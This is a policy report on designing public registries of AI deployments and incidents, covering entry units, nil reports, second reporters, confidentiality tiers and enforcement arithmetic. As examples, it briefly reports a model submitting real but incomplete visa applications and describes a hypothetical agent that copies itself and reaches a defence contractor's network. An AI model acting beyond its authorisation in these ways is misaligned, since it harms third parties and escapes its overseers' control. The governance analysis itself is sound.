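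*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a database of AI agents' failures, drawn from public sources, with required fields for how the agent worked and what controls it had. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 would instead require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents themselves, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), gives the deadline as seven days after discovery and the maximum fine as $2 million.

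| Proposal | What one entry describes | Main reason to file | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKernon and colleagues | A model or family of models | Buyers may use only registered models | Models used only inside the company |
| Hadfield, for agents | An agent, linked to whoever is answerable | Others must check registration before dealing with the agent | AI systems that aren't agents |
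| AI AGENT Act draft | An agent or its provider | Permission to represent users | Systems that don't act for a user |
| Estonian draft | A code linked to a person | Proof of who is acting | Companies' agents, at first |
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | An incident | None, because researchers write the entries | Incidents that nobody has made public |
| US House bill | An incident | Fines | Incidents the developer hasn't noticed |

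Werbach's scheme comes closest to describing a deployment, but it covers only agents. A general deployment register would therefore have to use the same basic unit as the government inventories.

### What counts as one entry

The most useful deployment entry covers one system that one organisation uses for one purpose. An agency that uses the same chatbot to draft letters and to rank job applicants would file two entries, because a mistake in ranking can keep someone from getting a job. Both entries would include the model's registration number, so anyone who found a fault in the model could look up where organisations use it.

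This unit works poorly for general office tools, since employees may use a chatbot for hundreds of small tasks. An agency could file one entry for all of them, plus a separate one for any use that affects decisions about people, money or safety. Some agencies would hide important uses in the general entry, so auditors would need to ask employees how they use the tool.

Agents are harder to count. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical home assistant that makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents to improve an internet connection. The agents end up using a defence contractor's network, and nobody can establish which one was responsible. The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human, from "thick" identity, which separates agents into lasting units with their own goals. It proposes a new kind of corporation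 that humans own and AIs run.

A deployment registry needs only one entry for each group of agents that an organisation authorises. The entry would name the organisation and state what the agents may do without approval and how many may run at once. A thousand copies could then share one entry, and investigators would have to use the organisation's own logs to identify the copy that went wrong.

The registry also needs a rule for counting incidents. Hoefer reports that one of Anthropic's models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website in May and August 2026, after a practice form failed to load. That could count as one incident or 20. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the treatment of repeated failures as unresolved. If each cause had one entry, with a separate field for the number of events, readers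 could use either total. Companies might group unrelated failures under one cause, so registry staff should be able to split an entry.

### When an update needs a new filing

McKernon and colleagues propose letting developers group similar models into families. A new version would need a full filing only if its size, computing power or training data exceeded the family's previous maximum by, for example, 20%. A model released more than two years after the family was first registered would start a new family. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

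The 20% rule allows large cumulative growth without a full filing if developers compare each version with the largest one before it. Four successive increases of 19%, for example, would double a model's size (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0), although a half-yearly update might reveal the growth later. If developers compared each version with the last full filing instead, the second increase would bring total growth to 42% and require a new filing.

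An agency should submit a new filing when it changes the system's purpose, the people it affects, what it may do without human approval, or the model family behind it. The amount of technical change is a poor guide to whether a new filing is needed, because an agency can give an unchanged model the power to stop payments. Other changes would need only a dated line in the entry's history. Officials will sometimes misjudge which changes matter, but a reviewer can see the dated line and question the decision.

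### Nil reports and exemptions

Kuwait's nil report and California's first inventory show how easy it is to declare nothing. A nil report should name the offices asked, the records searched, the period covered and the official who signed it. It should also list any systems the agency considered but left out, and the exemption it relied on for each. California's prison department would then have had to list COMPAS or give a reason for omitting it.

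The same rule would make incident reports more informative. A company that finds no incidents in 100 transcripts has shown much less than one that finds none in 100 million. Each company should therefore state how many transcripts it searched and how it searched them.

The drawback is that nil reports would take more work, and these made up most of the returns that the arms register lost between 2007 and 2015. A small agency with no AI spending could therefore file a short form based on two or three standard searches of records such as its contracts and software list.

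The registry should also list the exemptions that filers claim. Wei and Heim describe American state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had taken the key too. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Filers should have to enter "zero", "unknown", "not applicable" or "withheld" instead of a blank or a dash.

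### One filing for many authorities, but two reporters

An AI failure in a hospital could concern a medical regulator, a privacy regulator and the police. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center has one contact point for oil spills, rail accidents and other emergencies, and passes each report to the right agencies. An AI registry could do the same. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separate state and sector schemes may produce data that is too inconsistent to combine. A common form would also avoid this problem.

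If one filing goes to many authorities, they all receive the same mistakes. One party's filing can still safely serve many authorities, but the registry should never copy it into the other party's form, because a match between the two entries would then be no evidence that either is accurate.

Suppliers could list the customers deploying their AI, and registry staff would compare these lists with the customers' own entries. Cloud providers could confirm who was renting computing power, but often not what it was used for. Hadfield, and McKernon and colleagues, propose requiring organisations to check a model's registration number before using it, which would help to enforce registration. A finance ministry could go further and refuse to pay any AI supplier's invoice that lacks a deployment number. This would not catch free tools or AI features bundled into other software, and it could delay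 urgent purchases.

For incidents, the second reporter may be a customer, a bystander or another company. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. But consumers rarely report such problems to a government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of those who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. AI service providers should therefore have to forward serious complaints to the registry.

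A registry that accepts reports from several sources can be nearly complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US Federal Aviation Administration's database. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

Opening a register to outsiders also invites false reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests collecting reports from parties that deal with an agent, but warns that attackers could file fake ones to distract regulators from real incidents. Staff should treat an outside report as a reason to ask questions, and publish it as fact only once they have some evidence.

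### A public tier and a restricted tier

McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly everything in their model register confidential, apart from a public page showing whether a model is registered. Confidentiality may suit a model's technical details, but it would be a poor rule for deployments, because people whose benefits or job applications depend on a system need to know that it exists and what it does.

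A better default would be to publish the user, supplier, purpose, scale and effect of each deployment. Security weaknesses and details of fraud checks could go in the restricted tier, which auditors and parliamentary committees could read. The public entry would show which fields were withheld, why, and when someone would review that decision. METR's table of redacted evidence from Anthropic is a good model.

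Some intelligence systems can't have a public entry. The registry could still publish the number of hidden entries for each government department or, if even that would reveal too much, for the whole government.

### What makes honest reporting worthwhile?

Suppose a company would lose $200,000 in business by reporting an incident, and the fine for hiding one is $1 million. Reporting makes financial sense only if the expected fine is larger than the loss:

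chance of being caught × $1,000,000 > $200,000

The chance of being caught must therefore be above 20%. If a company that is caught also loses the $200,000 it was trying to save, the threshold falls to about 17% ($200,000 / $1,200,000).

Now suppose registry staff catch 5% of hidden incidents through their own checks. To make reporting worthwhile, the fine would have to exceed $4 million. If customers also reveal 20% of them, independently of the staff, the total chance becomes:

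1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 24%

The original $1 million fine is then enough. Adding a second reporter can work as well as quadrupling the fine, and legislators may find it easier to agree on.

A fixed fine fails when disclosure costs a company more than the fine. A company that would lose $50 million by reporting an incident would save money by hiding it, even if it were certain to pay the $1 million fine. McKernon and colleagues would set fines as a share of a developer's yearly turnover and, more importantly, stop buyers from using unregistered models. Hadfield adds that a government could suspend a model's registration to halt its use quickly. Suspension could disrupt hospitals and businesses that rely on the model, so regulators might hesitate to use it for a paperwork offence.

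### Checking entries and estimating what is missing

Registry staff don't have to check every entry to find out whether a register is reliable. If 10% of entries are false, the chance that 30 randomly chosen entries include at least one false one is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If 10% of a register's entries are false, checking 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one, provided the checkers recognise a false entry when they see one. If they spot only half, the chance falls to 79%. If only 1% of entries are false, it is 26% even with perfect checkers, so 30 checks are likely to reveal a common problem but not a rare one. Finding no false entries would not prove the register accurate, since one with 9.5% false entries would produce that result about one time in 20.

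Random checks also do little to deter individual filers. In a register of 3,000 entries, checking 30 gives each entry a 1% chance of selection, so the fine in the earlier example would have to exceed $20 million. Sampling is a good way to measure accuracy, but second reporters are a better deterrent.

To find deployments missing from the register, staff should start from an outside list, because a sample of the register's own entries can't include them. If they picked 200 AI contracts at random from government payment records and found 150 in the register, the register would contain about 75% of contracted systems, give or take six percentage points. The share of all deployments could be lower, because free tools and tools built in-house have no contract. Staff should publish the estimate each year beside the number of returns.

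The registry's staff should have the authority to demand documents, annotate disputed entries in public and refer false ones for fines. This would take only a small staff. At the 15 minutes that American road safety officials spend on each crash report, screening 10,000 entries would take 2,500 hours. If one entry in ten needed another five hours of questions, the total would be 7,500 hours, or between four and five full-time jobs. The BWC's secretariat has almost that many staff, but they aren't allowed to question the submissions they receive.

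### A sample deployment entry

The employment department, supplier and figures in this example are fictional.

| Field | Sample entry | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Number and status | D-0418, in use; earlier versions remain visible | New York employers replacing old audits with new ones |
| User and responsible official | Employment department, head of claims | Officials passing on answers that nobody can explain |
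| Purpose | Scores unemployment claims for possible fraud | Descriptions that only repeat a legal definition |
| Stage | In use since 1 March 2027 | US entries with no known stage |
| Supplier, model and contract | Example Analytics, ClaimScore 4, contract 77-210 | Entries that nobody can match with a sale |
| Effect of the output | A score above 80 pauses payment until an official reviews the claim | Users deciding privately that a score doesn't count |
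| Scale in 2027 | 1.2 million claims scored, 31,000 payments paused | Counting major and minor systems the same |
| Last important change | 14 September 2027: threshold cut from 90 to 80 | "Nothing new to declare" year after year |
| Tests | Outside test, April 2027: 35% of flagged claims were legitimate; report attached | Claims of accuracy without evidence |
| Withheld | Fraud indicators, which could help people evade checks; review in January 2029 | Omissions that readers can't see |
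| Search behind the return | All 14 divisions, contracts and software lists; two systems left out, with reasons | California's first inventory |

### A sample incident entry

The incident entry describes a failure of the same fictional system.

| Field | Sample entry | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Number and category | I-0093, permanent; category "wrongly paused payments", open to revision | Totals that change when someone reclassifies an incident |
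| Deployment | D-0418 | Incident counts with no measure of use |
| Start and end | 14 September to 2 October 2027; both dates known | Incidents dated by when they became public |
| Noticed | 29 September, through claimants' complaints | Deadlines that hide slow detection |
| Judged reportable | 30 September | Delays in deciding what counts |
| Reported | To the registry on 1 October, to claimants on 6 October | The Philadelphia police's 81-day wait |
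| Sequence of events | The new threshold wrongly paused 5,000 payments; after officials released them, the software paused 900 again | Cruise's omission of the dragging |
| Size | One cause, 5,900 pauses, 5,000 people | Confusion over what the total counts |
| Cause | Suspected: nobody tested the new threshold | Guesses that readers mistake for findings |
| Search for similar cases | All claims scored in 2027; none found | The case that Anthropic's first scan missed |
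| Second account | A legal aid group reports 14 people still unpaid on 10 October | A single account that nobody can contradict |
| Confidential source | One employee; only registry staff can see the name | Fear of reprisals |
| Status | First report; full report due 15 December | Early mistakes that stay uncorrected |

*The Agent Incident Registry* also keeps permanent identifiers separate from classifications, as databases of software weaknesses do. The label "suspected" resembles the marking in one classification system that Sidhu and colleagues review, where each label is either "known" or "potential". Early reports of complex failures often contain errors, so investigators should expect to revise them and should keep every earlier version.

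### Burden, trade secrets, security and box-ticking

Filing would probably take less time than critics fear. If each of the 3,611 uses in the latest US federal inventory took two hours to describe, as American officials estimate for a crash report, the total would be about 7,200 hours a year, or roughly four full-time jobs across the government. Finding the systems would take longer than describing them, as it does for BWC declarations, but agencies need to know which AI they use anyway.

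The number of fields still matters, because BWC officials cite the effort of filing as a main reason for not filing. Suppose agencies file a 12-field form for 90% of their systems, but a 40-field form for only 50%. The long form collects more information, an average of 20 fields per system instead of about 11, but it leaves half of the systems unreported, and these could easily include the worst ones. A registry should therefore start with the short form and let staff ask follow-up questions about the systems that matter most. The 11 fields in the sample deployment entry are close to the limit for an ordinary deployment, and an entry for a scheduling tool could omit several of them.

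Companies can reasonably object to publishing a model's design or training methods. Hadfield compares the restricted tier to tax records, which officials can read but the public cannot. But a supplier has a much weaker case for hiding that a government uses its product to score benefit claims, since the claimants help pay for it.

The security objection is harder to dismiss, because a restricted tier full of AI weaknesses would attract spies and criminals. Experts have warned that even Estonia's simple register could create security risks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that incident reports could leak data and that attackers could exploit the reporting system itself. It recommends making reports tamper-evident, so that readers can tell if someone has altered them. A registry can also limit the damage by not collecting model weights or passwords, and by publishing weaknesses only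 after companies have fixed them. A breach would still be possible, which is another reason to collect fewer fields.

Officials could also fill in every box without making anything safer. Specific fields help, because an auditor can test whether officials review every paused payment but not whether they exercise "appropriate human oversight". It also helps if staff check the entries and tell filers what they found. Both measures depend on money for checks, and a government that can't afford to check every entry would do better to register only its most consequential systems and check those properly.
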